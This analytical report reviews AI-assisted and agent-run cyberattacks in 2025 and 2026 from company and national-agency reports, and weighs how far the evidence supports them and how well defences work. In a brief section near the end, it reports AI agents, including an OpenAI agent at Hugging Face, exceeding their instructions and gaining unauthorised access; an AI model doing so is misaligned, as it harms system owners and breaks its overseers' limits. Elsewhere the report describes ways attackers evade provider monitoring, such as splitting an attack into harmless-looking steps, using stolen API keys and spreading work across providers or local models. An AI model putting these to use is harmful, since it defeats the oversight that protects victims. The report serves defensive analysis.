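The campaign was unusual for its time. Of the 832 accounts, only 54 (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement, while 69% used it to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

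Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise. The sample is also limited to accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, and Anthropic itself designed the score. The figures are better evidence of a change in what Anthropic catches than of a change in attackers as a whole.

Outside evidence is stronger for a less ambitious campaign, in which the attackers used AI only for help with phishing and scripts. In October 2025 the security company Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group it calls UTA0388 was using language models. The Stack reports that Volexity based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions. The same month, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that group and another one. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) adds that at least one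 of the email addresses behind the accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages. That address links OpenAI's records to evidence from the attacks, which nobody has published for GTG-1002.

### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months before the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code in a data-extortion campaign against 17 organisations. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), the criminal automated almost every phase, including reconnaissance, credential theft and breaking into the networks. Claude helped decide which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes.

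Anthropic considers GTG-1002 the more autonomous of the two, because people were still directing operations in the extortion case. But the extortionist let Claude decide which data to take, a decision GTG-1002's operators kept for themselves. A single percentage for autonomy measures how much of the work the AI did, so it doesn't show who made the important choices.

### The cases of 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. The table shows five cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

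| Case | Attacker, according to Anthropic | Targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Spies linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations | Stole email from at least 8 organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a government authority |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Companies in several industries | In one breach, stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider |
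| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Stole student and citizen records and entered a retailer's systems |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Stole 26 gigabytes from one victim and access keys from an AI vendor |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 political and related organisations | Gained internal access to at least 14 |

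Some of these attacks were fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, the attackers collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, so the most autonomous operations were not always the most harmful. People also continued to choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them.

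Anthropic describes the techniques, such as phishing and the use of stolen credentials, as familiar. However, two of the groups also found previously undocumented software flaws. GTG-10007 ran a research programme that identified more than a dozen possible flaws in one month, and GTG-50029 used a new flaw to enter at least four websites. Defenders may therefore recognise the type of attack but have no fix for the flaw it exploits.

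CyberScoop (2026) summarised the report as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. The cases show small groups running large campaigns, but Anthropic picked them because they were notable, and there is no count of unskilled attackers who tried and failed. The two undergraduates, who were studying in a school of computer and communication engineering, were hardly novices. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security.

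This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the cases, which addresses the main complaint about its 2025 report. One case also has some outside support, because Microsoft had described in July 2026 the method that GTG-20006 used to steal data and deliver malware through hotel networks. This makes the attack more credible, but the claims about AI's part in it still rest on Anthropic's logs.

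OpenAI has published much less about intrusions. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024, including scam and propaganda networks. OpenAI found that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and had gained no new offensive capability from its models. Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report a month later. The two findings are compatible, because GTG-1002 gained speed and labour from Claude but relied on existing tools.

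OpenAI's later threat reports contain little that is comparable to Anthropic's cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026), published in February, covers scams and influence operations, and the June report covers two influence operations. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the October report is also about propaganda. Attackers may prefer Claude Code, which 80% of the accounts in Guru and colleagues' study misused. OpenAI may also detect fewer intrusions or choose not to publish them. The lack of published cases therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models are safer from misuse.

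### Banning accounts

A ban cuts off an account's access at once, but the attacker can return. OpenAI found that a propaganda operation, probably Russian, had resumed using its models after an earlier disruption. Neither company has published how many banned attackers come back, or how quickly.

Bans are even less useful against attackers who use stolen API keys. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. GTG-50029 ran its campaign on stolen keys for a month, mixing its requests with those of the keys' owners. If a provider revokes a stolen key, it interrupts an honest customer's work, and the attacker may have other keys. Criminals also sell stolen keys to resellers, who replace each one when it stops working.

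### Classifiers for cyber misuse

After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began building prototypes for detecting autonomous attacks early. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, its most capable models had safeguards that block individual requests for prohibited activity, such as ransomware development and mass data theft. To catch decomposed attacks, the company will also need signals for behaviour that extends over many steps, and it is developing these.

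Detection works some of the time, since every published case is an attack that was detected, and monitors have caught many attacks split into harmless-looking steps in laboratory tests. But neither company has published what share of real attacks its classifiers catch or what share of legitimate security work they block.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, but attackers misused Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The safeguards on the stronger models may have deterred or stopped attackers. Limited access to some of those models, or misuse that Anthropic failed to detect, could also explain the difference.

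Monitoring may also become harder as models change. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a substantial decline in its ability to monitor Astra through the model's written reasoning. A provider would still have the customer's requests and the tool calls, which matter more than the reasoning when the customer is the attacker.

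### Verified access for defenders

Both companies let approved security professionals do work that they restrict for other customers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers higher-risk activities that both attackers and defenders carry out. OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak. The company's news page, *Security*, lists an expansion of Daybreak in August 2026 and a version for "frontline defenders" in September.

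These programmes should reduce false alarms, because honest testers probably far outnumber attackers. The companies have not published how many testers still face wrongful refusals, or how many attackers have applied or been accepted. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Verification also fails if someone steals a verified customer's credentials.

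OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that the company introduced in November 2026 and trained to find software weaknesses while staying within the limits researchers set. These limits should help honest testers avoid damaging systems they have no permission to touch. They offer less protection against an approved user who lies about having permission, because that user also sets the limits.

### Holding back the strongest models

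Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies the offensive abilities of its most capable model before releasing it more widely. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. It planned a broad release but reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a limited group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

GTG-50020 was a real test of this safeguard. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic reports that all of them failed. This is encouraging, but this was only one criminal, and a successful thief might have gone unnoticed. A well-funded state group could do better.

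Restricting the strongest models does not prevent attacks with weaker ones. All five of Anthropic's 2026 cases involved models outside its Fable and Mythos lines, and attackers can also use open tools and models. Restrictions mainly help by giving defenders time to repair weaknesses.

### Sharing threat information

AI companies pass indicators and findings to governments, security companies and victims. A warning can help a victim that has not noticed the attack, because the victim can then change the stolen passwords. Neither company has published how many victims found an intruder because of such a warning, or how often the warning came before the attacker took any data.

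Outside evidence can also expose misuse that an AI provider has missed. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, whose findings also independently confirmed who was involved. Although this case was not an intrusion, a company that has suffered one could help in the same way by sending the AI provider the times and network addresses of the attack.

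## Incident reports from responders and national agencies

Incident responders, the specialists an organisation calls in after a break-in, have outside evidence that most of the AI companies' cases lack. They work from the victim's logs, and sometimes from servers the attackers left open to the internet, so they can often confirm what an intruder did. But they rarely have the instructions the attacker gave the AI, so they must infer its role from the traces it left.

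Most companies that employ incident responders also sell protection against the attacks those responders describe. On the day Google reported the first fully automated attack, for example, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its AI defence product. National agencies have no products to sell, but they publish less detail.

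### Thousands of credentials in six hours

Between April and June 2026, before ARTEX came out, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up a team of AI agents. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, investigated and suspects the attacker was after money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and handled errors without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own network addresses.

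Summaries of Google's September report differ on what the six hours cover. SiliconANGLE counts the theft of the credentials, while CyberInsider also counts building the operation. Neither seems to count the original break-in. If CyberInsider is right, the case is more impressive, because Anthropic's Klein considered the framework the hardest part of the GTG-1002 campaign to build.

The attacker's identity is also unclear. SecurityWeek attributes the case to TeamPCP, a criminal group that has planted malicious code in open-source software, but SiliconANGLE covers TeamPCP separately and doesn't connect it to the six-hour theft. SiliconANGLE also doesn't explain how the victim noticed the intruder.

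In September Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against a real target, but state-linked groups were working on such systems. One group with suspected links to China tried to design and build an automated framework with Google's Gemini but did not complete it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a China-linked espionage group did build an automated system, which could send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. If a group divides an attack among several providers' models, each provider receives only part of it.

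### The spread of ARTEX

ARTEX came out in July, and the FBI has traced malicious use of it to August or earlier, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Marchive (2026) reports in *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* that the wider wave of attacks with such frameworks began in Asia in September. Early victims included banks and other financial institutions in South Korea and Japan.

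On 8 October the developer withdrew ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub because of the abuse, but it kept spreading. A count of ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, and 90% of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and honest testers run some of these consoles, so the count measures how widely people have installed ARTEX, not the number of attacks.

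The best-documented ARTEX campaign is by Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group used ARTEX to speed up a supply-chain attack on ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder compromises a supplier to reach its customers.

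ConnectWise sells a backup service that customers allow into their Microsoft 365 accounts. Storm-0940 stole the service's credentials and used them to enter customers' systems. At the accountancy firm, a large transfer could pass for a backup, but here the attackers logged in as a real backup service. A customer who checked which application had logged in would have found one it had approved.

The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants (organisations' separate areas within Microsoft's cloud). Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that most of the targeting failed. But since September the group has broken into organisations in government, defence, finance, energy and other sectors. In several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. Microsoft has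 said only that there were "many" successful break-ins.

A three-hour attack can begin and end while nobody is at work. If the accountancy firm checks its alerts from nine to five on weekdays, a three-hour attack that starts at a random time has about a two-thirds chance of falling entirely outside those hours, while a three-day attack would always overlap with them.

*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) also cites Microsoft's figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. This was probably a peak, because Microsoft counted more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October, which would have taken less than 40 minutes at that rate.

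Microsoft and other security companies warned of the attack on the backup service, and ConnectWise shut down several services. Microsoft then linked the attack to Storm-0940 because network addresses that ConnectWise had reported matched those in Microsoft's investigations. The match is good evidence that the same people, or at least the same servers, were involved in both the attack and the activity Microsoft had investigated.

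The security company CrowdStrike attributed another ARTEX campaign, in October, to a China-based group it calls Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine of them. An attacker can accept a low success rate when each attempt takes little effort, and nine compromised organisations may be enough for espionage. The Hacker News' summary doesn't cover what the malware did or how the victims noticed it.

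### Three servers behind attacks on Japan

Attackers sometimes leave their own servers unprotected, which gives investigators much better evidence than a victim's logs. The security company TrendAI examined three such servers that were used against organisations in Japan, and found tools, target lists, results and command histories. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the company's findings on each server.

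The first attacker used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework, with 44 agents covering the attack from reconnaissance to data theft. In a short period in October, the agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, 16 or more of them in Japan. Not all of these organisations were necessarily broken into. TrendAI concluded that the framework was running a structured process, because it had produced a report in the same format for every target.

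On the second server, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan it and to write tools. The campaign lasted 24 days in August and September. In one intrusion, the attacker stole land and business records, passwords and email. The attacker also looked for AI services to take over for cheap computing.

The third attacker was an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January and seems to have used AI only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI found no evidence that the three attackers were connected, and it doesn't know which AI models they used.

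News reports could call all three cases "AI attacks", but agents ran the whole process only in the first. Without the servers, investigators might have struggled to tell the cases apart. TrendAI also found that the attackers still relied on finding familiar weaknesses.

### Google's report of an unattended attack

On 16 November Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. Otto reports that Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group investigated it. They found the attackers' code and a staging server, where intruders collect material during an operation. The attackers' system, exploit_agent, used several AI agents to find and exploit software flaws. Some of its models came from leading AI companies, and others ran on the attackers' own machines, where no provider could monitor them.

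Data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google described the attackers as Russian-speaking because the code contained comments in Russian, but did not name a group or a state. That caution is sensible because the comments indicate the language of whoever wrote the code or instructed a model to write it, but are weak evidence of who employed them. Otto's account does not give the number of victims or the damage they suffered.

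Google also found two other frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, being used against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. Google considers it highly likely that attackers will keep using such frameworks, because the tools require little skill and are easy to run against many targets.

### What the national agencies reported

The agencies published their reports within a few weeks of one another. India's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, described the most direct financial harm. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), attackers changed business records or approval arrangements at financial firms and their suppliers, then let the ordinary payment process send out the money without setting off an alert.

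CERT-In found that AI agents had cut the time between entry and final damage in one campaign from days to a few hours. India's cybercrime centre put the unauthorised payments in attacks of this kind at tens of millions of rupees or more. CERT-In gave no total for the cases in its November advisory and did not name the attackers, although it had blamed a group called Crafty Falcon for a wave of similar attacks earlier that month. It is unclear how the victims discovered the payments. CERT-In lists independent checks and reconciliation among the weak points, so some victims may have found out only when their accounts failed to balance.

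Switzerland announced its first confirmed attacks with AI agents in late November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five cases, four of them successful. Three of the targets operated critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water supply. The attackers broke into two of the three but caused no major disruption.

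The Swiss agency has not named the victims, and nobody knows who was responsible. The agency mentioned ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of tools available online, without linking either to the five cases. The agents tended to look for known vulnerabilities that the victims had not patched, and they switched methods when a defence stopped them.

In the same week, Italy's incident response team described campaigns in which AI agents broke into many systems within a few hours. The team had observed some of these cases itself. It found that the agents could adapt within seconds and combine several weaknesses, such as a configuration error and a stolen password, in one attack.

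Britain's NCSC drew a similar conclusion in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, also published that week. Some of the attacks it has seen since September disabled internet-facing services, and others gave attackers a foothold from which agents could continue. The attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as missing or default passwords and credentials left in shared code. Organisations can therefore prevent many of them with ordinary maintenance, if they fix the weaknesses before an agent finds them.

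In the United States, CISA said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. It named the tools ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. The FBI had warned about ARTEX alone on 13 November. On 5 December it extended the warning to the whole class of tools and added law enforcement to the list of targets. The FBI named no victims, and neither agency gave a count.

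### Break-ins without a criminal attacker

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to Otto, the agent did not appear to have specific targets. No attacker directed it, so the case doesn't belong with the campaigns above. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* also distinguishes human hackers who use AI from "mindless, reward-hacking bots", meaning agents that pursue a high score in ways their developers never intended.

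CERT-In disclosed that AI agents under research and evaluation had also exceeded their instructions and gained unauthorised access to systems in India. It is not clear whose agents they were.

A monitor that looks for a customer's harmful intent would find little in such cases, because the harmful step comes from the agent. Monitors that score the agent's actions are better suited to these cases, as they were to planted instructions in Pramod and colleagues' tests. Whether anyone ordered the actions hardly matters at first to the organisation whose systems the agent enters, because it has to stop them either way.

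### How investigators infer that AI was involved

An agent's commands reach the victim through the same programs a person would use, so log entries may not show that AI was involved. Investigators rely on several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

The strongest evidence comes from the attackers' own files. TrendAI had the framework and its reports, and Google had the code of exploit_agent. An AI provider's records are equally direct, but they cover only its own model.

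Evidence from the style of the code is weaker. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first case in which the company believed criminals had used AI to help exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The attack script had teaching-style explanations, a tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score for the flaw. Google had high confidence that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw, though it did not think the model was Gemini.

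An invented score is a good clue, because a criminal has little reason to make one up. Tidy code with many explanations is a poorer clue now that so many people write software with AI. Suppose every agent-run attack contains AI-written code, and so do 80% of attacks that people run by hand. Finding such code would then multiply the odds that an agent ran the attack by only 1.25. The code would show that AI wrote a tool, as on TrendAI's third server, but not that AI chose how to use it.

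Speed is also an uncertain sign of autonomy. Ordinary scripts could make thousands of sign-in attempts a minute long before language models existed, so the rate of 2,900 a minute in the ConnectWise attack shows only that the attack was automated. Microsoft must have based its conclusion that Storm-0940 used ARTEX on other evidence.

A change of method after a failure is more informative. The Swiss and Italian agencies both describe agents that tried something else when they met an obstacle, and the Italian agency reports that this took seconds. A fixed script can't do this unless its author foresaw the obstacle, and a person would usually need longer. An investigator with good logs could therefore look at what happened just after each failure. But a skilled team working from prepared alternatives could look much the same, so this evidence is strongest when the new step fits an error that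 nobody could have expected.

Matching network addresses tied the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, and Russian comments suggested that exploit_agent's developers spoke Russian. This evidence is about who was responsible, not how much of the work the AI did.

### Noisy attacks made of ordinary actions

Google found that the automated tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Italy's agency warned that each action on its own looks like normal traffic from a user or a program. Google's finding, if correct, gives defenders an advantage, but the Italian warning suggests that they could easily miss the attack.

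Both can be right, because Google is describing the traces of a whole attack and the Italian agency is describing a single action. A hundred thousand sign-in attempts in a day are unusual, even if each one looks like an ordinary customer's. The Italian agency advises defenders to look at where requests come from, how often they arrive, how much data moves and in what order things happen. This advice also follows from the theory of decomposed attacks, but here it comes from people who had observed real ones.

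Storm-0940's campaign made more than 1,000 failed login attempts on each of 48 accounts, and nearly 98% of all its activity returned a response that the account was locked. Much of this activity was pointless, since a locked account normally rejects even the right password. Any organisation that counted its locked accounts could have noticed the campaign.

The same campaign also spread attempts thinly over many other accounts. An organisation that received only a few of them would have had little reason to react. Microsoft could see the attempts together because it runs the sign-in service for all the tenants. A cloud company is therefore a third party that can notice a split attack, alongside the AI provider and the victim. It can link events across victims who don't know about one another, even if the attacker runs an open-weight model that no AI provider monitors.

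The Indian payment cases support the Italian view most clearly. The attackers moved money through approved processes without triggering an alert. Detectable activity in the earlier phases doesn't help much if the step that causes the loss triggers no alert and nobody has connected it to the rest.

Whether defenders notice the noise in time remains in dispute. Google's evidence consists largely of forensic traces, which investigators examine after an attack. A log read the next morning will clearly show 2,900 attempts a minute, but an intruder who needed three hours will have gained access long before then.

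The published cases may also make agents seem noisier than they are, because quiet attackers are harder to find. Suppose agents carry out 100 attacks, half noisy and half quiet, and defenders discover 40 of the noisy ones but only 5 of the quiet ones. Then 40 of the 45 known cases, or 89%, would be noisy. Google's observation is good evidence about the attacks that responders have investigated, but weak evidence about unreported ones.

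### Whether people still direct the attacks

On 16 November, Google reported an attack with no person in the loop. Less than three weeks later, the FBI warned that human attackers still direct the campaigns, and The Hacker News added that people had chosen the targets and overseen the runs in the cases documented so far.

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Google was describing one operation and the FBI a whole class of them. If agents ran one attack unattended while people directed a hundred others, "human attackers still direct them" would be a fair but incomplete summary.

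The accounts also cover different phases of an attack. The announcement concerned an attack that AI ran from end to end. The sentence Otto quotes from Google covers an attack only as far as entry, referring to attackers who "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". Google also found scripts for later phases, including reconnaissance inside the network and password guessing, but the quoted sentence does not show that an agent chose when to use them. The FBI's description covers the phases from reconnaissance to data theft.

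Whether a person directed the agent depends on what counts as directing. One of the files in exploit_agent contained instructions for the user on where to enter API keys, so its developers expected a person to set it up. Somebody also had to start it. By Mayoral-Vilches' veto test, someone who starts an agent and walks away no longer directs it, but an official deciding whom to prosecute might reasonably disagree.

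The two accounts would still conflict over who chose the French websites. If a person picked them, people still direct even the most automated attack in the way the FBI means. But the system may have chosen them because they ran software with a flaw that the agents could exploit. The published facts fit either explanation. To settle the question, investigators would need a complete record of the operator's commands between the start of the run and the break-in. Finding no human decision in that record would be stronger evidence than finding no trace of one on a server.

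On balance, AI agents have now broken into networks unattended, but there is much less public evidence of criminals leaving them alone to move through a network, choose what to steal and make money from it. Still, Google took only about ten weeks to go from having seen no fully autonomous attacks to reporting one.

### Why the counts are unreliable

No agency or company has a reliable number for agent-run attacks in 2026. The published figures measure different things, as the table shows.

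| Source of the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | More than 2,250 | Cloud tenants that Storm-0940's agents tried to enter |
| CrowdStrike | More than 200, then 9 | Organisations that Vapor Panda targeted, then those where it planted malware |
| TrendAI | At least 19 | Organisations that one attacker's agents tested for weaknesses |
| Switzerland | 5, then 4 | Confirmed attacks, then successful ones |
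| CISA | "Numerous" | Incidents, without separating attempts from break-ins |
| FBI | None | – |
| Count of ARTEX consoles | 8,427 | Installations visible online, including those of honest testers |

Success rates are even harder to compare. Four of the five attacks in the Swiss figures succeeded, or 80%, against less than 5% for Vapor Panda, but the Swiss attackers may not have been any better. CrowdStrike counted everyone Vapor Panda had targeted, whereas the Swiss figures depend on organisations coming forward, including small and medium-sized companies that reported voluntarily. Organisations are more likely to notice and report an attack that succeeded than one that failed.

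The Swiss figures also changed. In its first notice, the agency said the attackers had succeeded in every case it knew of. Two days later it reported four successes in five, without explaining the change. The obvious possibility is that a failed attack came to light in between, but the agency could also have reclassified one.

Adding the figures together would count some victims more than once. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and CISA may all have investigated the same organisation, and outsiders cannot check because most victims are anonymous. The terms also vary. CISA counts incidents with agentic offensive frameworks, while the FBI calls the technology behind them "Super Intelligence". John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, assumes that all attackers now use AI in some way. If he is right, a count of attacks "involving AI" would include every attack.

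Some reports appear before investigators have established the facts. In September, while the investigation was still under way, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* that an agent had gone on to access the company's files and data. Activity that looks like an attack may also be harmless. Hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of the repair of two software flaws in October, but Google found that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them. Their number therefore greatly overstates the danger, but anyone who ignored them all would miss the few that worked.

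Public databases can add errors. *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its AI-written summary presents Google's September report as a single item covering attacks around the world in 2025 and 2026. A researcher counting entries would record one incident where there were many. If the monitor created another entry from a different article about the same report, the researcher would count the same attacks twice.

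The rise since September is still probably real. The British, Swiss, Italian, Indian and American agencies all reported these attacks within about a month, and several of them had investigated cases themselves. But publicity also leads organisations to look for AI in incidents they would previously have recorded as ordinary break-ins, so some of the increase may be relabelling. To distinguish relabelling from a real increase, agencies would have to re-examine intrusions from before September for the same traces.

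## Measurements and surveys of how ready defenders are

Incident reports describe organisations that attackers have already entered. Evidence about how well prepared other organisations are comes from measurements across many incidents, tests of defences as organisations have installed them, and surveys that ask organisations about themselves. The measurements are the strongest evidence, but most come from companies that sell protection, and the large ones are slightly old. The data in Verizon's latest breach report ends in October 2025, Mandiant's report covers the calendar year 2025, and the figures from Google and the NCSC stop at the end of August 2026, just before the wave of attacks with agentic frameworks began in September. The figures therefore describe defences before that wave and can't show how they have held up since.

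### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a global median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days a year earlier. The median was 122 days for both espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under stolen identities.

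Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase largely to intruders who stayed for a long time on edge devices, such as routers and the gateways through which staff connect from home. These devices usually can't run detection software. The increase doesn't mean that a typical victim became slower to notice, because a few more long intrusions can raise the median. For example, if five intrusions lasted 2, 6, 11, 14 and 40 days, the median is 11. Adding two that lasted 122 days raises it to 14 without any change to the first five.

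Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024. In the other 48%, someone outside the organisation alerted them. Both percentages leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, and Mandiant's clients could afford to hire specialists, so the share of all victims who find the first evidence themselves may well be lower.

Methods that link events into one attack also fail on long intrusions, because the logs of the early events have been deleted. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. Kutscher reports that intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. A victim that kept logs for 90 days would have deleted the record of the break-in about 310 days before discovering the intrusion. Mandiant sensibly recommends keeping logs for much longer, though it also sells investigations that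 rely on them.

Dwell time is a poor measure of readiness for fast attacks. Storm-0940's agents gained privileged access in under three hours in several cases, less than a hundredth of the 14-day median. Faster attacks could also lower the median without defenders improving. If a criminal steals the data and sends a ransom note the same evening, the dwell time is a few hours, even if the victim's security team noticed nothing. It would be more useful to measure how often victims detect intruders before the damage is done, which neither the median nor the 52% figure does.

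The hand-off between criminal groups has become faster too. One group often breaks in and passes the access to another, which carries out the ransomware attack. Kutscher puts the median time between entry and hand-off at more than 8 hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. This is mostly a change in how criminals organise the work, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. A minor malware alert may therefore be the victim's only warning before a serious attack, so Mandiant advises treating such alerts as urgent, but a team that receives thousands of them a day cannot do so for every one.

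### Why the figures on entry disagree

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* combines data from many contributors. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents and 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was the first time in the report's 19 years that stolen credentials were not the most common way in.

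The 31% figure covers all exploitation, with or without AI, although ThaiCERT's headline links it to AI. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers think slow patching contributed more to the change than AI did, though they expect newer models to make it worse. Mandiant similarly blamed most successful intrusions in its own cases on human and organisational failures, and did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

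Other counts give very different results, because they cover different victims. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) contains two of them.

| Cases counted | Period | Share that began with a software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon's confirmed breaches | November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% |
| All intrusions Mandiant investigated | 2025 | 32% |
| Some of the incidents on Google Cloud | July to December 2025 | 44.5% |
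| Mandiant's cases involving major cloud and online software services | July to December 2025 | 2% |

Verizon and Mandiant report similar shares of intrusions that began with exploitation, but they differ on the trend. Mandiant has found exploitation to be the most common way in for six years running, so its data show no sudden change in 2025. In the cases involving cloud and online software services, 83% of intruders got in through identity weaknesses, such as stolen credentials or a phone call that tricked the help desk.

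The rise to 44.5%, from 2.9% in the first half of 2025, is the largest apparent change in Google Cloud's figures, but the earlier number may represent a single case. The percentages for that half-year all fit a sample of 34 incidents. If the sample was that small, the increase is credible but its size is not. Google suggests that attackers may have turned to software flaws because its default settings had blocked easier ways in. That is possible, but Google sells cloud services and has a commercial interest in that explanation.

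The NCSC's figures show that patching alone would leave much of the problem unsolved. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations started with attackers exploiting public-facing applications, exploiting remote services, sending phishing messages or misusing valid accounts. The last two need no software flaw, so the intruder at the accountancy firm, who logs in as the bookkeeper, would succeed even on a fully patched network.

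### How soon attackers exploit a new flaw

Once a software maker discloses a flaw, attackers race to exploit it before customers patch it. Google Cloud found that the time between disclosure and mass exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. In one case, criminals were using a flaw in a popular web framework to install cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of its disclosure.

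AI can help both attackers and defenders work faster. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an autonomous research agent had found. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. The agent's work was useful to defenders, but attackers also learned from the disclosure where to look. Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to use AI to study patches and announcements than to search for unknown flaws.

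Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before the software's maker knows about it, and such a flaw is called a zero-day. Kutscher reports an estimated mean time to exploitation of −7 days, meaning seven days before a patch came out, and concludes that exploitation before the patch has become routine. That conclusion doesn't follow from the mean alone. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days, but a customer who patched within a week would have been safe from nine of the ten.

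How much fast patching can achieve depends on this distinction, because it can't stop an attack that comes before the patch. Google's newer data suggest that known flaws account for most of the growth in exploited flaws in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the increase to the rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

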